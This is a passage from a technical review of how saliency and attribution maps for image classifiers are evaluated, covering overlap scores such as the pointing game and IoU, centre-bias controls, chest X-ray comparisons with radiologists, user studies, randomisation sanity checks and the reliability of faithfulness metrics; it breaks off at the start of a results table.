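The ImageNet figure for Integrated Gradients uses a zero reference. Grad-CAM ranks last on the birds and first on the photographs, while the other two methods keep their order. This is weak evidence, because the gaps are small and the large square patches suit Grad-CAM better than small parts such as eyes do. Still, it suggests that the size of the planted evidence can change which method ranks first.

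Results from one network may also not hold for another that performs the same task. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests on tabular data, some inputs cancel the effect of others. On a network built by hand for this task, a sampling version of the Shapley value had an error of 0.055, compared with 0.175 for Integrated Gradients. On networks trained to do the same task, the errors were 0.068 for the Shapley version and 0.060 for Integrated Gradients. Lee and colleagues think that cancellation pushes the gradients to zero in the hand-built network, whereas a trained network spreads the operation over many neurons.

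Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before anyone uses maps to look for unknown cues. The developer trains a network that has to use a known cue, then checks whether the chosen method finds it. If the dry run uses the same kind of photographs and the same network design as the real application, the gap between the two is much smaller than with artificial birds. The developer still has to decide what kind of cue to plant, and a method that finds a watermark may miss a change of hue.

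## Object outlines and human users

Many collections of ordinary photographs include boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the objects. Testers can compare a map with an outline without removing pixels, retraining the classifier or planting a cue, but the outline is not necessarily the correct explanation.

### Three overlap scores

The simplest comparison is the pointing game, introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016). The tester makes a map for one class and finds its highest-scored pixel. The pixel counts as a hit if it lies on an object of that class, and as a miss otherwise. The score is the share of hits for each class, averaged over the classes. Zhang and colleagues also accepted points up to 15 pixels outside the object, to avoid penalizing methods that produce very coarse maps.

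The pointing game ignores every pixel but one. Its energy version uses the whole map, and measures how much of the total score falls inside the annotated region $B$:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i\in B} s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, with no negative values. Even a uniform map does well on this measure if the object is large. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, therefore also report the lift, which is $E$ divided by the share of the image that $B$ covers. If 60 per cent of the score falls in a box covering 25 per cent of the image, the lift is 2.4. A uniform map always has a lift of 1.

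Intersection over union (IoU) compares shapes. The tester keeps the pixels above some threshold, such as half the map's maximum, and calls this region $H$. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H\cap B|}{|H\cup B|}$$

If $H$ has 20 patches, $B$ has 25 and they share 15, the IoU is 15/30, or 0.5.

The pointing game and IoU can rank the same methods in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their own method on one network. The contrastive version, which subtracts a map for "not this class", scored 85.1 per cent in the pointing game on a collection of everyday photographs, compared with 79.3 per cent for the plain version. But when they drew boxes around the highlighted areas of ImageNet photographs, the contrastive version's boxes failed to reach an IoU of 0.5 in 57.0 per cent of cases, compared with 38.7 per cent for the plain version. The contrastive maps usually mark only the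 most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for a hit but too small for a good box. Similarly, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method scored higher than Grad-CAM in the pointing game (94.7 against 89.0 per cent) but lower on IoU (26.1 against 37.8 per cent).

The threshold used to turn a map into a box also affects the IoU. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) drew boxes from maps made by class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 per cent of each map's range increased the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 from 0.53 to 0.59, but halved the share that reached 0.5, from 0.14 to 0.07. At the lower threshold, the typical box was almost six times as large as the radiologist's, so its IoU couldn't exceed about 0.17 even if it contained the radiologist's box entirely.

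### When the classifier doesn't use the object

Take the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them, and compare it with one that looks at the dog. A map can mark either the dog or the snow, which gives four combinations:

| | Map marks the dog | Map marks the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses the dog | Faithful, high overlap | Unfaithful, low overlap |
| Classifier uses the snow | Unfaithful, high overlap | Faithful, low overlap |

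The overlap score depends only on the column. It matches faithfulness in the first row and is the opposite of faithfulness in the second. A high score is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if the tester already has good reason to think the classifier relies on the object. High accuracy isn't a good enough reason, because a classifier can also achieve it by relying on snow.

Zhang and colleagues show a photograph in which the map for "sink" peaks on the faucet. They count this as a failure and suggest it happens because sinks and faucets usually appear together. But if the network learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map correctly shows what the network used.

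*AttributionLab* (2023) calls it confirmation bias when people see the object highlighted, assume that the network uses it, and accept the map. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) lists a similar practice as faulty for text classifiers, where researchers compare the scores of words with labels that people gave those words.

Measurements also show that a map can overlap well with the expected area without being faithful to the classifier. Kuturin and colleagues ran their detector of AI-generated photographs on real photographs that an AI tool had edited in one place, and compared each map with the area that the tool was asked to change. They used average precision, which is high when the map ranks the pixels inside that area above the rest. It was 0.462 for a blob in the centre of the image, 0.256 for occlusion and 0.170 for random scores. In a removal test on the same photographs,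 occlusion clearly beat random scores, but the blob did not. The removal test favoured occlusion because both relied on blurring, but that can't explain the blob's high overlap score.

The outline of an edit is also an imperfect record of what changed. For one of the tools, a median of 34.5 per cent of the changed area lay outside the requested region, so a map could lose points for marking real traces of the edit there.

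### Centre bias

Photographers usually put their subject in the middle, so a map that always highlights the centre can do well on overlap without depending on the classifier or the image. Zhang and colleagues included this control in the original pointing game. On the everyday photographs, pointing at the centre was right 69.5 per cent of the time. LRP, on one of the networks, was right 68.1 per cent of the time, a score that might seem respectable without the control for comparison.

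They also tested a harder subset of images, in which the object covered less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object was present. The centre scored 42.6 per cent there and their best method 72.3, a much wider gap than on the full set (69.5 against 85.1). On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, the centre scored only 27.7 per cent.

An edge detector can be a stronger control than the centre. In Kuturin and colleagues' pointing game, an edge detector scored 0.650 and the centre 0.560. Occlusion, the best explanation method that gave a usable map for every photograph, scored 0.605. The centre becomes a stronger control as the target grows, because a large edit almost has to cover the middle. On average precision, their best map beat the centre by 0.336 to 0.290 for the smallest edits but lost by 0.925 to 0.743 for the few very large ones.

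Medical scans have an even more regular layout, since the heart and lungs are always in about the same place. Qiu's control takes the box that a method produced and, without resizing it, moves it to a shifted, random or central position. The method has to beat the best of the three. For an enlarged heart, a fixed box passed a lenient threshold every time, so success on that finding didn't show that a map had located anything. Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM beat the control on only two to four of the other seven annotated findings in a large American collection.

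Qiu also made maps from a separate network never trained on disease labels. These maps show where a scan differs from a thousand others at the same position, and they don't depend on the classifier. Averaged over all eight findings, 50.4 per cent of the boxes from these maps reached an IoU of 0.1, compared with 48.4 per cent for class activation mapping and 53.3 per cent for Grad-CAM. So a map that explains nothing about the classifier can locate disease about as well as one that is meant to explain it. When Qiu multiplied these maps by the class activation maps, the combined maps had the best overlap of the three methods compared but agreed least with the effects of covering parts of the scan.

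*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) recorded where radiologists looked on chest X-rays and corrected for their shared tendency to look at the centre. After this correction, one radiologist's gaze was only slightly more similar to the other radiologists' average than to the central pattern (a score of 0.028, where zero means no difference).

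### The chest X-ray comparison

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022), the best-known overlap study in medicine, compared seven explanation methods with radiologists on ten common findings in X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined each finding to provide the reference. Three others, with 9 to 18 years of experience, outlined the findings again as a human benchmark. The study used two scores, IoU and the hit rate (another name for the pointing game).

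Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven methods consistently did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them. It fell furthest short of the radiologists on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) repeated the pointing game on 520 of these findings with their own classifiers. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the reference outline for 57.5 per cent of the findings with a convolutional network and 38.1 per cent with a vision transformer. The radiologists' points fell inside it for 88.8 per cent.

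Qiu applied the position control to the same collection and found that Grad-CAM's boxes did no better on average than boxes of the same size in a different place (0.598 against 0.606, where higher is better). The three radiologists' boxes did better than the same boxes moved elsewhere on four to seven of the seven or eight findings that could be tested, depending on how Qiu set up the comparison, while the two standard methods did so on two or three. The task is therefore possible, and its difficulty alone doesn't explain the maps' poor results. But the radiologists' outlines also differed in size, with the second group's median area only 68 per cent of the first group's.

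This is good evidence that a doctor shouldn't use these maps to find disease, but weak evidence about whether the maps are faithful, because nobody established that the classifiers relied on the outlined areas. If a classifier recognises a collapsed lung by the tube used to treat it, a faithful map would highlight the tube and score a miss in the pointing game.

The maps' resolution is another possible cause. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that if a finding covers fewer than about four cells of the network's last grid, a hit depends largely on how the finding happens to line up with the cells. Their brain tumour classifier was right on 97.9 per cent of test scans, yet Grad-CAM's peak fell on the tumour in only 19.9 per cent. Combining the last grid with a finer one and weighting the gradients differently raised this to 43.3 per cent without changing the classifier.

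*MedicalPatchNet* (2025) points out that Saporta and colleagues' IoU results also cover only cases where the classifier correctly detected the finding. Doctors need the most help when the classifier is wrong. A map that looked odd in those cases could be useful even if it never located a disease precisely.

Chapagai and colleagues tested this idea at three sites. They divided the share of each map's score that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered, and checked whether this ratio was higher for correct detections than for false alarms. For the convolutional network, a correct detection had a higher ratio than a false alarm 48 per cent of the time at the hospital that supplied the training data and 62 per cent of the time in Hanoi, where 50 per cent would be chance. The classifier's own confidence did better at both sites, at 65 and 69 per cent. Adding the ratio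 to a confidence-based detector never brought a worthwhile improvement, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse because the relationship between the ratio and correct answers had reversed.

The ratio is a crude measure, and a radiologist might notice something subtler, such as a highlight on the wrong lobe of the lung. But a classifier can rely on the right region and still misclassify it. If it classifies a harmless shadow as a tumour, a faithful map will highlight the shadow, and nothing about the map will look wrong.

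### Four things to ask of people

Instead of assuming what a good map should look like, a researcher can give maps to people and see what they do with them. What the result means depends on the task:

| Task | Question to the participant | Correct answer | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which map do you find better? | None | Plausibility |
| Simulation | What will the classifier say about this image? | The classifier's output | Whether people have learned how it behaves |
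| Error detection | Is the classifier's label right? | The true label | Whether people know when to trust it |
| Debugging | Is something wrong with this classifier, and what? | A planted fault | Whether people can find the fault |

The 2025 user study of the Stable Diffusion test was a preference study, so it shows which maps people found convincing. The other three tasks have answers that a researcher can check.

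### Catching wrong labels

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran an error-detection study with 320 members of the public. Each participant saw a photograph, a ResNet-34's label for it and the network's confidence, and had to decide whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. The others also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map
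- a map from Extremal Perturbation (EP), which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high
- a map from a salient-object detector (SOD), which marks the most noticeable object without using the classifier
- the three training photographs with the same label that the network found most similar (3-NN)

Half of the participants judged ImageNet photographs and half judged photographs of dog breeds. In each set, a third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had ordinary mistakes, and a third had been altered to fool the network. These were the average accuracies, in per cent:

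| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| EP | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| SOD | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| 3-NN | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the similar photographs helped significantly more than Grad-CAM or SOD, and the three kinds of map didn't differ significantly from one another. On the dog images, EP and the similar photographs made people significantly worse. Since two thirds of the labels in the pool were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent, which is higher than any group scored on the dog images.

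Maps look more useful on unaltered photographs when results are weighted to match how often easy and hard cases occur in ImageNet. The network alone, accepting its own labels above the best confidence threshold, was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw only its confidence reached 84.8 per cent, and those who also saw a map reached up to 88.8 per cent. However, the group shown SOD maps also improved. Those maps contain no information about the classifier, so part of the benefit probably comes from drawing people's eyes to the object, which a study without this control would have attributed to the explanation.

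Nguyen and colleagues also found that three automatic scores (the pointing game, IoU and a box-based version of IoU) correlated poorly with how much the maps helped people. All three measure overlap, so this result doesn't show whether deletion curves or other removal tests predict usefulness.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could detect a classifier's errors, using nearly 1,000 participants and four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM and BagNet's built-in maps. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct class. The explanations made people trust predictions even when they were wrong, and did not differ enough for people to reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The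 second task is useful because participants can't simply believe whatever explanation they are shown.

Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which explanations did not offset the harm a biased model did to clinicians' decisions.

### Predicting the classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used simulation to test explanation maps with 1,150 participants. People first studied images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, explanation maps. They then predicted its answers for new images without maps. If a group that had studied maps did better than one that hadn't, the maps had taught them something about the classifier.

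Colin and colleagues found that maps helped people when a classifier of huskies and wolves relied on the background, and when people had to learn how a network sorted leaves that non-experts find hard to classify. Maps didn't help people understand a network's mistakes on ImageNet. The study also found that a method's score on a faithfulness test poorly predicted how much the method helped, which extends Nguyen and colleagues' finding about overlap to faithfulness tests.

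Taking the maps away before the test is sensible because a map's shape can reveal the predicted class, as L2X's choice of pixels did. Participants who could still see the map might guess the answer without having learned anything about the classifier.

### Finding faults nobody suspects

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for classifiers of dog breeds. Some classifiers were sound, while others had faults such as wrong training labels, backgrounds that predicted the breed, or randomised weights. Participants saw predictions and explanation maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale. They relied mainly on whether the predicted labels were right and failed to identify the faulty classifiers from the maps.

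This matters most when a fault doesn't cause wrong labels. If every Labrador in the test photographs has the same background as the Labradors in training, the classifier's reliance on that background won't show in its predictions, and only the map could reveal it.

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) made the task more realistic in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on dog photographs and X-rays with a planted cue, such as a small tag, a stripe or a blurred background, and confirmed that the networks relied on it. They then considered a user who doesn't know about the cue and may have no images that contain it. The maps can alert this user only if a faulty network's maps of ordinary images look different from a normal network's. The methods they tested were ineffective in this situation, especially for cues like blur that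 don't appear as a distinct object. Some maps also wrongly suggested that a normal network relied on a cue.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar result with trojans, another name for planted backdoors. The team put 12 trojans into an ImageNet network and tested 16 explanation methods on images that already contained a trigger. The methods often failed to highlight the trigger. Like other backdoor benchmarks, this test needed no human judges. The team also tested tools that generate pictures of patterns that strongly affect the network. For these, people looked at the pictures and tried to pick the trigger from a list. Unlike explanation maps, these tools don't require an image that contains the trigger, and getting such an image is usually the hard part.

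### Whether people can be the standard

Nguyen and colleagues argue that explanation maps are meant for people, so researchers should test whether the maps help people do a task. By this standard, a faithful map fails if nobody can read it. They left the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP out of their main study because a pilot suggested that these methods' maps were too noisy to help anyone.

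Jacovi and Goldberg argued against grading explanations by eye because people don't know what the classifier does, so they can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to it. This is a strong objection to preference studies and to overlap scores, which replace a person's opinion of the map with an outline the person drew earlier.

The objection is much weaker against simulation, error detection and debugging. Participants in these studies answer a question about the classifier or its label instead of grading the map, and the researcher knows the answer. But their success still depends on more than the map. Most people can't tell similar dog breeds apart, so even a perfect map might not help them catch a wrong label. The poor results on dogs therefore don't show that the maps were unfaithful.

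A map can be useful without being faithful. The salient-object maps helped people check ImageNet labels because they marked the object, and they may be good enough for that purpose. But given a husky in the snow, they would mark the dog for both of the classifiers in the earlier table, so a developer could not use them to find hidden reliance on the background.

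## Checking the tests themselves

Different explanation methods often score best on different tests, and nobody has correct maps for ordinary photographs to check the tests against. Researchers can still look for basic faults in a test. A sound test should give a poor score to a map that doesn't depend on the classifier, and it shouldn't be easy to get a good score by tuning a map to the test. It is less clear whether a sound test should also rank the methods the same way on every photograph.

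### Scrambling the classifier

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether a map depends on the classifier it explains. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and made the map again. In the cascading version, they randomised the last layer first, then more layers at each step until no learned weights were left. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

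"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images. The network can only do this by memorising the images, so it does no better than guessing on new ones. A map that looks the same for this network and for one trained on the correct labels can't explain how the images relate to their labels.

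The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. The Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. In their maps of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept the signs.

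Multiplying by pixel values explains much of this. Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 0.8 and 1. If the trained network's gradients at the last two pixels are 1 and −0.5, gradient times input gives scores of 0, 0, 0.8 and −0.5. If the random network's gradients there are −0.5 and 0.7, the scores are 0, 0, −0.4 and 0.7. The rank correlation between the two maps is −1 with signs, but 0.78 without them, because the black pixels score zero in both maps.

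Grad-CAM's result also depends on the similarity measure. On SSIM, which compares the structure of two images patch by patch, its maps stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM therefore passes only if the other measures get more weight.

### Why noisy maps do well

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared the cascading test with a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on the cascading test, which judged methods by how much their maps changed. But they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the removal test, which blurred the highest-scored patches and tracked the class probability.

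One reason is that SSIM rewards noise. For two maps $A$ and $B$, its value in each patch is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(k_1 + 2 m_A m_B)\,(k_2 + 2 c)}{(k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2)\,(k_2 + v_A + v_B)}$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the means of the two maps, $v_A$ and $v_B$ their variances, $c$ their covariance, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ small constants. Maps of fresh random numbers have a covariance of about zero. If both have the same mean and a variance of 0.05, and $k_2$ is 0.0009, SSIM is about 0.009. That counts as an almost complete change, so random maps get a nearly perfect result. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage unrelated to what they reveal about the network.

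The other reason is that a network with random upper layers still has its trained lower layers. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero before and after randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, then with random weights the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution to the next unit at most about 3 per cent of the time.

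Randomising a layer barely changes the output of some networks. ResNets have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map of this network should hardly change either, but it would score badly on the test for that reason.

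Binder and several of his co-authors helped develop LRP, one of the methods they defend, and a blur-based removal test isn't neutral either. But their argument about SSIM doesn't depend on that test. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the network, not to rank methods that pass.

### When the correct map shouldn't change

The choice of images can also decide a test's result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. A random network therefore responds to the strokes, and a trained one uses them to recognise the digit, so the correct maps for the two networks may look much the same.

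Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the correct maps for trained and random networks differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether it was missing. In another, they combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed. Its map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its map for a random network covered both photographs.

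They conclude that randomisation gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation, and that the check may be too weak to separate methods. Their evidence is mainly example maps, not similarity scores over many images. Yang and Kim had also found that Guided Backpropagation produced similar maps for their object and scene networks, although both networks were trained and relied on different parts of the picture. Its maps seem to depend on the classifier for some tasks and barely at all for others, so there is still good reason to use it carefully.

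Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, propose two repairs to the weight test, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) also presents. Smooth MPRT averages the maps of several slightly altered copies of an image before comparing networks, so random speckle counts for less. Efficient MPRT avoids similarity measures. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, using the entropy of its scores:

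$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log_2 p_b$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of pixels whose scores fall in range $b$. If 90 per cent of a map's pixels fall in one range and 10 per cent in another, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the pixels in the random network's map spread evenly over eight ranges, the entropy rises to 3 bits.

Hedström and colleagues report that both versions are more reliable than the original. However, the entropy version detects a change only if the map becomes more disorderly. A gradient map may look like noise even for a trained network, in which case its entropy can't rise much, even if every score in the map changes.

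### Whether a test ranks methods consistently

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed a different kind of check from psychology, where researchers also measure things they can't observe directly. A test is valid if it measures what it should, and reliable if its results are consistent. Reliability can be tested without the correct maps, which testing validity would require.

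They treated each image as a judge that ranks the explanation methods, and measured how well the judges agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

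Tomsett and colleagues used 10,000 small CIFAR-10 photographs, one network, four explanation methods and an edge detector. They scored the maps by AOPC, the average fall in the class probability as the first 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels were removed. For a third measure, they removed 100 pixels one at a time and correlated each drop in probability with the pixel's score.

| Measure | Fill | Alpha with edge detector | Alpha without it |
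|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | Mean colour | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Most relevant first | Random colours | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | Mean colour | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Least relevant first | Random colours | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | Mean colour | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| One pixel at a time | Random colours | 0.10 | 0.09 |

All the values are low. Including the edge detector often raises them, because its rank varies less from image to image than the ranks of the real methods do. A study that reports only the higher figure could therefore overstate how well its test distinguishes real explanations from each other.

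Low agreement between images may reflect real differences between the methods rather than a fault in the test. If one method is better on photographs of frogs and another on photographs of ships, a perfect test would rank them differently on each. Still, the result shows that a method's average score is a poor guide to which map to trust for a particular photograph.

The averages over all 10,000 images had a more serious problem, because reversing the removal order reversed the ranking. When the mean colour replaced the removed pixels, gradient times input did best if the most relevant pixels were removed first and worst if the least relevant were removed first. The edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition did best when the least relevant pixels were removed first. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that this is because both give low scores to large areas of even colour, and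 replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information.

They also found that an image's scores on different measures were often only weakly related. A good map should cause a large average drop in one removal order and a small one in the other, so if the two measures agreed about map quality, their correlation would be negative. For SHAP it was 0.77, probably because some images' class scores fall easily whichever pixels are removed.

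### Larger comparisons

These results come from one network and one collection of images, but broader studies have found similar results. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) compared more measures on eight datasets. They also found that the measures seemed to capture different properties, and that results on one dataset need not hold on another. The measures differ partly by design. Deletion in the usual order checks the top of a map's ranking, deletion in the reverse order checks the bottom, and infidelity checks all the scores, so a method could do well on one and badly on another.

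Duan and colleagues compared rankings of their eight methods. The correlation between two rankings was above 0.8 in 2 of 18 comparisons between networks, 5 of 18 between datasets, and none of 9 between removal orders. They then tried ROAD on four combinations of network, dataset and order, and again found no correlation above 0.8. ROAD's better agreement on CIFAR-10 didn't carry over to these larger photographs.

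One solution is to combine 26 settings into one leaderboard. If method $p$ beats method $q$ in a share $P$ of the settings, $p$'s score should exceed $q$'s by $\log(P/(1-P))$. For example, a method that beats another in 20 of 26 settings should score about 1.2 higher. Gradient times input came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08, while deconvolution came last with −3.97.

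Duan and colleagues expect the bias from removing pixels to matter less across many settings. That would be true if the bias favoured different methods in different settings, but if the fill favours the same methods every time, adding settings makes the wrong answer look more certain. The three leading methods all measure importance relative to a reference, explicitly or implicitly, so a fill that resembles the reference could help all of them.

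Klein and colleagues (2024) built LATEC, a benchmark that covers 17 explanation methods and 20 measures, and found that conflicting measures can make rankings unreliable. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, most of them transformers. They ran the measures in Quantus, a software library with standard versions of many tests. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers.

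When Nishankar and colleagues compared maps with boxes around objects, the Grad-CAM family did best on convolutional networks and most transformers. Comparing the maps with exact object outlines showed that much of this success came from a measure on which high scores were too easy to reach. One faithfulness measure barely separated the methods. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, gave very stable maps but located objects poorly. Stability alone is weak evidence of quality, since a map that never changes is perfectly stable.

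Fixing every setting in Quantus makes the comparison repeatable, but another fixed set of choices could still produce a different ranking, as Blücher and colleagues found with different fills. So fixing the settings doesn't ensure, as Nishankar and colleagues argue it does, that differences reflect the networks and not arbitrary choices.

### Why agreement is not validity

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, found a more consistent kind of test. It resembles the grid pointing game, but two of the four photographs belong to the class being explained. With ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 for grids of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for grids from all of ImageNet. With the smaller VGG11, alpha stayed below 0.6.

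A map that highlights a single pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score without being useful. A test that ranked the methods alphabetically would have an alpha of 1, so high reliability shows that a test measures something consistently, but not that it measures faithfulness.

Fresz and colleagues also counted negative scores, which should fall on the photographs of other classes. This changed the ranking. B-cos, a type of network with built-in explanations, placed positive scores well, but its specificity was close to zero because it gave hardly any negative ones. Measures that were each reliable could still rank different methods first.

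Agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are right. Two removal tests that both cover pixels with grey squares can agree because the squares disrupt the classifier's output in the same way. ROAR and ROAD both usually gave maps better scores after smoothing, so a method that produces smooth but unfaithful maps could score best on both. Tests that define importance differently can also disagree without either being wrong. For example, if either of a cat's eyes is enough for the classifier to recognise the cat, a map that highlights only one eye should do well on insertion but badly on deletion, because the other eye is still visible.

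MetaQuantus, also by Hedström and colleagues, checks a test by making changes whose effect the researcher can predict. A tiny disturbance to the image or the network should leave the scores and rankings nearly unchanged, while a severe one should alter them. A test that always gives the same ranking fails the second check. A test with a steady bias towards smooth maps can still pass, because it may respond to both kinds of disturbance as it should. Planted evidence checks validity more directly, but only for the kind of evidence planted.

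### Controls and repeated runs

Random scores and edge detectors are useful for checking both explanation methods and the tests themselves. In the study by Tomsett and colleagues, the edge detector did well in the least-relevant-first test, which showed that a map could score well without using the network. Without this control, readers might have taken the test's results as evidence that deep Taylor decomposition was especially faithful.

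A single random map is a weak control because it may score well by chance. Tomsett and colleagues generated 100 random pixel orders, scored all of them on every image, and used the average as their baseline. The spread of the 100 scores also shows how much two scores can differ by chance. Explanation methods that use random masks or noise, and tests that retrain the classifier, also need repeated runs because their results can vary from run to run.

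Testing on more images gives a more precise average but doesn't reduce the variation between images. Suppose one method beats another by 0.02 on average over 10,000 images, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.2 across images. The standard error is 0.002, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet if the differences follow a bell curve, the better method wins on only 54 per cent of the images. A report should therefore include the spread between images as well as the confidence interval for the average.

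Large benchmarks also make many comparisons, and some will look significant by luck. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so 26 settings give 728 comparisons. Even if all the methods were equally good, about 36 of these would look significant at a threshold of 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For the 28 pairs in one setting, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0018. This guards against lucky results but doesn't correct for a biased fill, which can make every comparison look highly significant.

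### Maps made to win

Another way to check a deletion or insertion test is to search directly for the pixel order that scores best, as Wang and Wang do in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* (2024). The nearly optimal orders they find show how much existing methods' scores could improve. Wang and Wang also use these orders to study how settings such as the fill affect the result.

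Some new explanation methods include a test in their own design. Kavak and Wachinger's DiffIG steers the path of Integrated Gradients using a reward trained on an insertion-and-deletion score, and they then use the same score to evaluate it. With the steering switched off, DiffIG kept 96 to 99 per cent of its best result, so most of its performance seems to come from averaging over many paths.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised maps for the insertion test to find out which kinds of map score well on it. Their method, EQO, looks for the pixels that give the highest class logit when a fill replaces the other 90 per cent of the image. It then adds pixels to get the highest logit with 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent replaced, keeping those already chosen. The explanation map is the average of the five masks.

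EQO had by far the best insertion scores. On VGG16 it scored 0.729, while the best existing method scored 0.487. But its maps were broken into scattered fragments, and its deletion scores on ImageNet were worse than those of every other method. Reporting both the insertion and deletion curves would have raised suspicion here, although a method could also optimise both at once.

Zhang and McMillan then ran EQO on a completely black image to explain each class the network had not predicted. On six networks, EQO's edited image made the network predict the class being explained in 93 to 100 per cent of trials. The black image contains no evidence for a flamingo or a teapot, but EQO's masks mix black with a different fill colour, and the resulting pattern is enough to change the network's prediction.

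### The channel test

High insertion scores on real photographs could have the same cause. To investigate, Zhang and McMillan checked whether the score still depends on the internal features behind the original prediction. A channel is one of a layer's feature maps, and the last block of VGG16 has 512 of them. The test works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original photograph and record the probability of its predicted class.
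2. Set each channel in the last block to zero in turn, and find the one whose loss lowers this probability most.
3. Leave that channel at zero and repeat the search until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less.
4. Compute the insertion area for a map twice, once with the network intact and once with all the selected channels at zero.
5. Divide the second area by the first.

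The result is

$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A}$$

where $S$ is the set of selected channels. If the insertion area falls from 0.50 to 0.20, $\rho$ is 0.4, so 40 per cent of the score has survived. The channels depend only on the photograph and the network, so every map faces the same set.

These are some of the results on 3,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Map | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 $\rho$ | ResNet50 insertion | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 $\rho$ |
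|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
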